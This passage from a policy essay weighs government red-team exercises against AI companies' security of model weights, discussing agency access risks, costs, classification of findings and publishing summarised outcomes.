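One weakness of the comparison is that the Department of Defense was testing its own networks and could order its own staff to fix them, but it can't give such orders to a private AI company. Nevo's version deals with this by requiring critical findings to be fixed quickly. He also wants quarterly exercises, whereas Banerjee and Aarne mention only "periodic" ones. Either version would need legal authority to enforce repairs at a company that had not agreed to them by contract.

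### State access, cost and secrecy

A company has good reasons to hesitate before letting an intelligence agency test its security. The agency would learn how to reach the company's weights, and it might keep a newly found software flaw for its own operations instead of reporting it. Foreign customers might also wonder what else the agency had seen. In a proposal for federal regulation, Anthropic asks for safeguards against giving officials too much discretion, though it is discussing the government's role in testing models and licensing evaluators.

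Written rules could reduce these risks by requiring the agency to report every flaw it uses, stop once it can read real weights, and leave its records on the company's machines. The voluntary pilot would show whether the agency follows them. These protections would be weaker if participation became mandatory, because a company could no longer withdraw if the agency broke the rules. An independent inspector or a court could then settle disputes.

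Companies could instead rely on private testers. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, partly to avoid depending on governments for all the expertise and speed. Private testing would probably be enough for claims up to SL3. But no private team can fully imitate a leading state, so a company that wants evidence for SL4 or SL5 has few alternatives to a government team.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of skilled people. The Pentagon's testing office put the cost of assessing one large exercise at $400,000 to $800,000. At that rate, quarterly exercises at five AI companies would cost $8 million to $16 million a year. Attacks on AI companies might cost more, especially if the teams used up valuable undisclosed software flaws, but the Eligible Receiver exercise succeeded without any. Skilled people are harder to find, and 20 extra exercises a year would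 compete for them with the Pentagon's own exercises.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attack on a live training run could corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars, so they would confine the machine-learning attacks to test equipment. They admit that this makes the exercises less realistic and are unsure whether the exercises would be realistic enough.

Nevo argues that companies can't be expected to bear all these costs voluntarily, because much of the harm from a compromised AI system would fall on others, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. A mandatory programme would at least put the same burden on all of them. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that governments might eventually use procurement or regulation to make security measures compulsory.

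Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Banerjee and Aarne make a strong case for classifying the details of a working attack, but if the government classified everything, the public would know no more than it does now. A company could advertise that the NSA had tested it without revealing that the NSA's attack had succeeded. Classification could also slow repairs, since engineers without a security clearance could not read the findings. Nevo proposes faster clearances for key industry staff.

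The government could classify a red team's attack route and still publish the outcome. The Pentagon's testing office has released yearly summaries of its red teams' results for over a decade, including embarrassing ones, without explaining how to repeat the attacks. A similar summary for AI companies could give the class of attacker the testers imitated, their starting access, whether they reached the dummy weights and whether the defenders noticed. Anonymity would be hard to preserve, so the government would have to decide whether to name a failing company once it had fixed the flaw.
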